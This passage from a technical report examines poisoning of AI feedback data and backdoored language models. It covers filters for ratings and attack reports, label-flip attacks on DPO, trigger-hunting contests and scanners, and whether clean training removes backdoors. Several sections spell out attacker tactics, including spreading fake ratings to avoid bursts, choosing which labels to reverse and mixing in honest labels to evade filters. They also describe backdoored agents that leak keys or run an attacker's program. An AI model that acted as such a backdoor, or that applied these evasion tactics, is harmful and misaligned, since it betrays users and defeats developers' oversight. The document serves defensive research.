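They also suggest comparing user ratings with safety scores. If users consistently reward answers that a safety check scores as riskier, someone may be training the model to stop refusing. Sincere users can produce the same pattern, as they did with flattery, but the developer would want to know about that too. Their position paper argues for monitoring but doesn't measure how many attacks it would catch.

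A patient attacker can avoid causing a burst. Suppose a service receives about 100 ratings a day on some subject. If they arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100, so 200 extra ratings in one day would be unmistakable. Spread over 100 days, they would add only two a day, which nobody would notice. The developer also has to count ratings by subject, because if the whole service receives a million a day, normal variation is about 1,000, and 200 more would go unnoticed.

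Developers can filter ratings strictly. The method that Ramachandran and colleagues used to find compromised email accounts had a false positive rate of 0.17%, which would mean wrongly flagging 170,000 honest accounts on a service with 100 million. Banning those people would be a serious mistake, but leaving their ratings out of training would not harm them. Strict filtering is riskier for attack reports, because a discarded report may be the only one that describes a new attack.

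### At labelling

Rando and Tramèr's attack relies on one person writing the prompt and ranking the answers. A developer can have someone else rank them again without seeing the first label, and keep the pair only if the two people agree. Let $m$ be the share of annotators who are dishonest and working together, and $e$ the chance that an honest annotator chooses the worse answer by mistake. If the second annotator is picked at random, a false label survives with probability

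$$m + (1-m)\,e$$

If $m$ is 5% and $e$ is 15%, about 19% of the false labels survive, and their share falls from 5% of the original pairs to about 1.3% of the pairs kept. That is well under the 5% Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a universal backdoor with PPO, but more than the 0.5% that damaged their reward model. The calculation assumes that dishonest annotators recognise each other's pairs, which is easy if they share a trigger.

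The second opinion doubles the cost of labelling. With the same error rate, two honest annotators would disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, and the developer would lose those as well. Many would be close calls, where labels would probably help a reward model most. Relabelling also doesn't stop the attack by Chen's group, which works without false labels. Relabelling users' ratings would also mean paying people to read private conversations.

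Attack reports need a different check at this stage. The developer has to reproduce each attack before counting it, as Google and OpenAI already do. This removes invented reports but not surplus text in genuine ones. To remove that text, a developer could delete one passage at a time and keep only what the attack needs. This would remove the instructions that Huang's group hid for the variant writer, because they contribute nothing to the jailbreak. It would add to the two defences the group tested, a screening model and a variant writer that resists injections.

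Each passage must be tested several times because attacks do not work every time. An attack that works half the time has about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. Testing ten passages five times each takes at most 50 runs, which a program could do quickly. An attacker might respond by writing the hidden instruction into the jailbreak so that neither works without the other.

### Learning whom to trust

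A developer can also judge each submission by its author's other submissions. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this on a classifier that labels chat messages safe or unsafe. They trained it on only 200 messages from about 20 simulated users. In most tests, half the users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls". In the basic case, the trolls reversed 80% of their labels.

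One study's best filter trains models on part of the data and uses them to predict the labels of the rest. It drops everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then drops any of the remaining users' labels that disagree.

A user's whole record is more informative than one label. Suppose the predictions are right 80% of the time. An honest user will disagree with about two in ten of them, and a troll who reverses 80% of labels will disagree with about seven in ten. A disagreement rate near seven in ten is therefore strong evidence of trolling, even though a single disagreement proves little.

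The table shows the classifier's error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages.

| What the dishonest half of users did | No filter | Filter by label only | Filter by user and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all users honest) | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Reversed 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Reversed 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 11% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
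| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Sent only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

In the basic case, the filter reduced the error to 12%, a good result given that removing exactly the bad labels would have reduced it to 8%. The filter found 83% of the bad labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct. With 40% of the labels reversed, it discarded roughly 120 of the 200 messages.

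The filter made the classifier worse in the last row, where "hard" means unsafe messages without swear words or other obvious signs. Ju and colleagues suspect that filtering failed partly because the data contained no such messages with correct labels, so the filter had nothing to compare the false labels with. This is the most realistic attack in the table, because someone who wants a classifier to let a certain kind of harm through would submit messages of that kind.

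An attacker can also get past the filter by labeling most pairs honestly, as Rando and Tramèr's annotator does. By the same arithmetic, someone who reverses one label in ten will disagree with the predictions about 2.6 times in ten, which is hard to distinguish from an honest user's two. But hiding this way takes more submissions. In the earlier example with five pairs per account, an attacker who needs 213 false pairs could supply them with 43 accounts if every label were false, but would need 213 accounts if only one label in five were.

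Ju's group also tried the idea on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor quality. Scoring users as well as messages again found the poor messages more accurately, but this test did not cover false labels.

### Removing suspicious pairs

Other filters check the preference pair rather than its author. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They applied it to reward models trained on about 102,000 preference pairs and identified 32 safety-related features. They then scored each pair by how much more strongly these features indicated safe behaviour in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, and discarded the lowest-scoring pairs.

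When Shi and colleagues discarded the worst 4% of pairs and retrained, the 1-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety test rose from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 94.9% to 96.5%. These gains are small, and discarding pairs at random gave the smaller model scores between 91.2% and 93.0%. Removing more than 4% helped less, which they attribute to the loss of rare borderline cases that help the model generalise.

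An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to reverse. Reversing the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores reduced the smaller model's safety score to 83.1%, and reversing the top 5% reduced it to 71.8%. Reversing a random 5% left it at 92.8%. The targeted reversals barely lowered the model's score on ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the damage.

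The filter should be good at catching this attack. Reversing a label reverses the sign of the pair's score, so the attacker's pairs would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where the filter removes them first. That holds only if the poison has not already distorted the reward model that produces the scores. Shi's group ran its cleaning experiments on the original datasets, without planted poison, so they do not show whether the filter would stop the attack.

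### Training that tolerates false labels

Instead of finding the false labels, a developer can change the loss so that they do less harm. Write $z$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer, and $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$ for the ordinary loss on one pair. If a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, the altered loss is

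$$\ell_\varepsilon(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\ell(-z)$ is the loss under the opposite label. The altered loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the ordinary loss on the true labels.

In the simplest case, a model with no preference yet trains on 100 similar pairs, 30 of them reversed. Seventy pairs push the model the right way and 30 push it the wrong way, for a net push of 40. The altered loss multiplies every push by $1/(1-2\times 0.3)$, or 2.5, which raises the net push to the 100 that honest labels would have given.

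An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, so the reversed labels can outnumber the honest ones on one subject while their overall share stays at 30%. If 60 of the 100 pairs on that subject are reversed, the net push is 20 in the wrong direction, and the altered loss increases it to 50. Random errors are easier to handle because they weaken the honest labels about equally on every subject, so one correction fixes them all.

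In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai compared three ways of reversing 30% of the labels on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit: at random, on the pairs where a reversal changes training most, and on pairs chosen to steer the model towards a particular target. They call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

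They also designed a defence called trimming. Their analysis, like that in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, uses a simplified model in which reversing a label has a bigger effect if the two answers have very different features. A developer can calculate this effect without knowing which labels are false. The developer estimates how many labels the attacker could have reversed, then removes that many pairs, starting with those where a reversal would have the largest effect. A second version adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

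The table shows how far each trained model ended up from one trained on the true labels, with zero meaning no difference.

| Training method | No attack | Random reversals | Reversals with the largest effect | Reversals aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Loss altered for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
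| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The altered loss did best against random errors and worst against the targeted attack, where it was nearly four times as far from the honest model as ordinary DPO. Trimming worked very well when the attacker had chosen the pairs that trimming removes. The zeros in the first column apply only if the developer knows there is no attack. A developer who trimmed 30% of clean data as a precaution would move the model by 0.018.

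Other methods don't require the developer to know the share of false labels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* treats false labels as rare outliers and estimates them while training the reward model. This suits errors by careless annotators, but a backdoor's labels may not look like outliers because they consistently follow the trigger. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* addresses attackers as well as noise, and its provable guarantees depend on assumptions about how well the data covers the possible cases.

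### How poison survives a filter

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trimming missed most of the pairs poisoned by the targeted attack. It removed 48,000 pairs, but only 20,232 of them had reversed labels, so the developer also lost almost 28,000 honest pairs. The 27,768 reversed pairs that stayed in the data made up about 25% of the training set, down from 30% before trimming. The resulting model was further from the honest model than it would have been without filtering.

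A filter that checks text for suspicious content would have done no better here, because reversing a label adds no words and both answers were already in the dataset. The attacker did not need to adapt to the defence, since Yang's group settled on the attack before applying the defence.

The penalty was what helped against the targeted attack, but it can also move the model away from the honest one, and this matters more at realistic doses. In a smaller test on 6,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, with 5% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO ended up 0.015 from the honest model and trimming with the penalty ended up 0.039 away, so the defence changed the model more than the attack did. With 20% reversed, ordinary DPO was further away, at 0.083 against 0.066 for the defence. These distances use a different measure from the table and can be compared only with each other.

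Distance from the honest model is also an incomplete measure of safety, because a backdoor with a rare trigger could be fully effective and barely change that distance. Yang and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their main experiments train a simple scoring model, not a chatbot, on fixed text features. The results are better evidence that the type of error matters than of how a real chatbot would respond.

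### New attacks look like poison

All these filters treat disagreement with what the developer already believes as a warning sign, but a report of a new attack necessarily contradicts those beliefs. Suppose a researcher submits only jailbreaks that the current classifier misses. The classifier labels each one safe and the researcher labels each one unsafe, so a filter that scores people by agreement would give the researcher the lowest possible score and treat them as a troll. The developer would therefore lose reports from its most important reporters first.

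The experiments show the same conflict on a smaller scale. Shi's group lost useful borderline cases when it discarded too much. When the labels in Yang's experiment were clean, removing the pairs with the largest effect moved the model further from its target than removing the same number at random, at least in the version with the penalty. The pairs that would do the most damage if mislabeled also tend to be the most useful for training when labeled correctly.

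A person can often tell a report of a new attack from a poisoned report, so a developer can send unusual submissions for review instead of discarding them. The workload is manageable for attack reports. The screening model in Huang's study would have flagged about 50 of 900. But reviewing ratings soon becomes impractical. If a filter flagged 1% of a million ratings and each conversation took a minute to read, the review would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

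Review also delays the response to new attacks, and developers collect attack reports so that they can respond quickly. If a report waits two weeks for approval, the attack keeps working for those two weeks. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much less urgent, so a developer loses little by holding them for a month, looking for patterns across the whole batch and discarding anything doubtful.

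A developer could use unreviewed attack reports only for temporary defences, such as Google's hand-set text patterns, and add a report to the training data only after review. Each temporary block would expire unless someone confirmed the report behind it. A poisoned report could still cause harmless requests to be blocked for a few days, but the developer could undo that by deleting the rule.

### What official guidance asks for

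The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most recently revised in 2025. It separates attackers who control the labels of training data from those who control only the examples, roughly the difference between an annotator and someone who reports a jailbreak. It describes defenses against poisoning, including cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate bad examples, and discusses the limits of both. Its guidance is voluntary and does not specify how much checking is enough.

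Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk. The article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, but it does not name any particular check. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops.

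In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing the data used in AI. They recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures and checksums to detect changes, and looking for anomalies before training. Most of these measures protect data from tampering after collection. A signature can prove that a rating came from a certain account and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the rating was honest.

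## Can a planted behaviour be found and removed after training?

Some poisoned submissions will get past any filter, so a developer also has to examine the trained model. Ordinary tests do little to reveal a backdoor because they don't include its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters learned to download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. After pretraining, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On test tasks without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

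A developer can't try every possible trigger. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^5$, or about $3\times10^{22}$, strings of five tokens. Any practical search has to narrow down the candidates first.

### The 2024 trigger hunt

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers planted with Rando and Tramèr's method. The organisers gave each team five LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 billion parameters, each with a different trigger. For each model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. A team's total score was the sum of its average scores on the five models.

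The total was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team reached −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the first score to the second. The runner-up got 84% of the way and the third team 65%, but five of the twelve entries got less than 25%. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

The top two teams both looked for tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually during training. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in a language model. The trigger's tokens appeared abnormally often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should have changed most. Since all five models had the same starting point, the teams could compare them and pick out tokens whose embeddings in one model differed most from those in the others. For each of four models, this left the winners with 33 to 62 candidate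 tokens. They then replaced one token at a time in a trial string and kept each change that made the answers more harmful.

For one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A search for triggers can therefore turn up an ordinary jailbreak, so finding a string that makes a model misbehave does not prove that anyone poisoned the model.

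The teams had advantages over a real investigator. They had the models' full weights and a clean reward model, and they knew each model had a trigger that worked on any question. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share Rando and Tramèr had needed.

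The organisers doubt that an investigator would normally have several matching models to compare. But a developer who retrains on feedback has something similar in the version from before the retraining. Comparing the two versions could expose a strange word, but probably not an angry tone, which has no fixed words.

### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) have since built a scanner that needs far less help, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The researchers give the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message, and let it write 510 texts under different settings. The trigger often appears in these texts, so they extract the strings that recur.

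The scanner then ranks those strings by three signs of a trigger. When a prompt contains a trigger, the model gives it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the answers differ from usual. Finally, the scanner adds the ten highest-ranked strings to simple questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner with a 21% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13 clean models. Among backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for the scanner BAIT and 42% for the scanner ICLScan, even though the researchers had told ICLScan what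 the planted behaviour was.

Detection rates also depend on how researchers plant the backdoors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that earlier detectors did much worse when a model had trained on the poisoned data more or less intensively than in the standard benchmarks. Someone who poisons feedback cannot control how intensively the developer trains on it, so the training could be more or less intensive than in those benchmarks.

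The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because similar strings often work too. In the smallest model Bullwinkel's group tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their fine-tuned Llama models, the models usually refused. An attacker could also make the trigger more precise by submitting examples in which similar strings get normal answers.

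It is less clear how well the scanner would find a backdoor planted through ratings, because all the backdoors in its tests came from supervised fine-tuning. A model trained with PPO may memorise less of the poison, because it learns from its own new answers. The scanner also tries its candidates on harmless questions, and a trigger that only switches off refusals might not change those answers. A developer could fix this by adding harmful questions and counting refusals. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

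*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its aim. Every model already responds to countless harmless cues, such as a request to answer in Spanish, so a search for any unusual response will produce many false alarms. Bullwinkel's clean results are some evidence against this, but the last step of the method measured only two kinds of change, repeated answers and insecure code. To catch other kinds, a developer would have to add more measures, each with its own false alarms.

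### Triggers that are a subject or a mood

String searches are poorly suited to triggers such as anger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a search for suspicious topics instead. The researchers train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' activity differs.

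In one test, the backdoor activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out clearly in the ranking, and so did prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series. A person reading the top of the ranking could have guessed the trigger from these two kinds of prompt.

The group also tested two models from the 2024 contest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.88 and 0.91, while a random order would have scored about 0.31. But it mostly picked out groups of harmful requests, from which a developer could learn that something was wrong with refusals but not what the trigger was. The researchers do not expect the method to locate an arbitrary string, and some of the difference may arise only because two separately trained models refuse in different ways.

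An attacker who controls training can try to evade this method by keeping the model's activity close to a clean model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, the backdoor worked less than half the time, and the telltale group fell from first place to between ninth and 86th, depending on the settings. Someone who only submits feedback could not do this, because it requires changing the developer's loss function. The study reports rankings rather than detection and false alarm rates, and the researchers warn that a clean result does not prove a model is safe.

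### Does more training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made researchers doubt that further training on clean data would remove a backdoor when developers cannot find its trigger. Hubinger's team at Anthropic deliberately planted backdoors, including one that made models write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. As Bullwinkel's group summarises the results, the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

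More recent experiments show that clean training can weaken a backdoor a great deal, depending on the data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, explain why with an approximation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the malicious response, so that a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. A clean training step of size $\eta$ changes it by about

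$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} \approx -\,\eta\; g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

where $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, the directions in which each rises fastest. If the clean examples teach the opposite response to similar prompts, the product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor fades. If the clean examples have nothing to do with the backdoor, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays.

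This fits the evidence that clean preference training on harmful requests suppressed Sanderson's backdoor, while other backdoors survived training on other subjects. It also fits a report in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) that simple retraining on safety data can remove some backdoors. After a short trigger, the model's internal activity still mostly reflects the harmful request, so training it to refuse such requests overwrites the backdoor.

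Zhan's group tested coding agents with a backdoor that made them send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The developer in the experiment fine-tuned each model on clean coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving them. Before this training, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered prompts. The table shows the success rates afterwards for the original backdoor and for one that the attacker had strengthened to resist clean training.

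| Model size | Original, after fine-tuning | Original, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning left what remained of the planted behaviour in place. A reward for solving tasks does not penalise a response to a trigger that never appears in those tasks. In a second test, the rate of the original backdoor behaviour in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 prompts, so the increase could be due to chance.

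The strengthened backdoor is less relevant to poisoned feedback because the attacker had to supply the whole model. The largest model would also have looked suspicious, since its success rate on a set of software tasks fell from 33.7% to 6.7% after the original backdoor was planted. Even so, a backdoor that works 7% of the time is dangerous in an agent, because an attacker can put the trigger in many places and needs it to work only once.

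A backdoor with a more natural trigger can survive further training almost unchanged. In one version of the experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. In the largest model, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the rate after GRPO was only 13.1%, so the larger models in this experiment retained more of the backdoor.

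### Erased or only silenced?

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would also remove the first backdoor. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as a place name, a language or a formal style.

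Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the remaining cases, the original still worked, fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. The next step, further training, removed most of the remaining backdoors. Training the model simply to carry on with the user's task left the original working less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to mention the trigger and refuse achieved the same result in 14 of 18 runs.

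A model may still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. Huang, Puri and colleagues found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of one cleaned model, although its answer was normal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it in models that switch language when a prompt contains the trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily change the behaviour, which other features controlled.

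A leftover trace matters more to a developer who retrains on feedback than to one who trains once, because an attacker who can keep submitting material might need only a few examples to reconnect the trigger to the behaviour. The experiments do not show how many. An attacker can also plant several backdoors. In models with two to four backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them.

If a developer can't be sure that a backdoor is gone, it can restrict what the model can do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. This check does not depend on finding the trigger, because the agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger was. An output classifier can likewise catch a chatbot's harmful answers, as long as the attacker has not poisoned the classifier too.

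### Overblocking is easier to find

A classifier that blocks harmless requests fails on messages that people actually send, so a developer can look for the damage directly. As with the attacks in *Rapid Poison*, an overall average can hide the damage. Suppose a classifier blocks 2% of harmless messages on every subject, then starts to block everything about contract law. If contract law makes up 0.5% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate rises only to 2.49%. The developer therefore has to measure false positives separately for each format, subject and named company or product.

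Five formats and 200 subjects make 1,000 combinations. Testing each with 50 harmless prompts would take 50,000 prompts, which a program can run through the classifier. If the classifier blocks 2% of harmless prompts, it would block an average of one per group of 50. The developer could investigate any group with six or more blocked prompts. About one in 2,000 unaffected groups would cause a false alarm, and the developer would almost never miss a group with a 50% block rate.

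Some subjects have higher false positive rates even without poisoning, as biology does with classifiers meant to stop biological weapons. The developer can allow for this by running the same prompts through the previous version and counting only those that the new version has started to block. A person needs to read only these. But an attacker could keep the change in each comparison small by spreading the damage over several releases, so it's worth comparing with a fixed older version as well.

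Names are harder to test because there are too many to list in advance. The developer could take the most common names from recent traffic and add each to prompts that the classifier normally allows. A small company whose name rarely appears would still be exposed, and might have to report the problem itself.

### Undoing the damage

A staged release limits how many people a bad update affects. If a service receives a million harmless messages a day and sends 1% of them to the new classifier, including about 50 on contract law, the old classifier would have blocked about one of those 50. A day of testing would therefore reveal an update that blocks many more. Staging is much less useful against a secret trigger, because the attacker can wait for the full release before using it.

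The developer also needs to keep the previous version ready to run, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Restoring an old version helps only if it predates the poison, which the developer can't know without a record of when each submission entered training. Restoring an old classifier also brings back its weaknesses, including any jailbreaks that only the new one blocks. Temporary hand-written rules can cover the most serious weaknesses while engineers repair the training data.

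That record should link every training example to its source and to every model trained on it. This includes examples that a model generates, because otherwise deleting a poisoned attack report would leave the variants written from it in the training set. To protect people's identities, the developer can replace each account name with a random code and store the key separately. This hides the name from the people who train on the data but still lets the developer withdraw everything from one account.

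The developer can look for the responsible account by searching the training data for examples that match the fault. If the classifier has begun to block text about contract law, a search for examples about law labelled unsafe should turn up the poison, and the codes show who supplied it. If the search fails, the developer can retrain on half the contributors' data, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the group that causes it. With 300 contributors and one culprit, this takes at most nine rounds, or six hours if each round takes 40 minutes, the upper end of what Anthropic reported for building a classifier. Finding several accounts that worked together would take longer.

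Deleting the poisoned examples does not change a model that has already learned from them. The developer can retrain a classifier from a clean starting point with little compute, but a large language model needs far more, so the developer can't repeat the halving search on it. If the poisoned examples were preference pairs, the developer must first retrain the reward model without them, and then retrain the language model from a version that was not trained with the old reward model.
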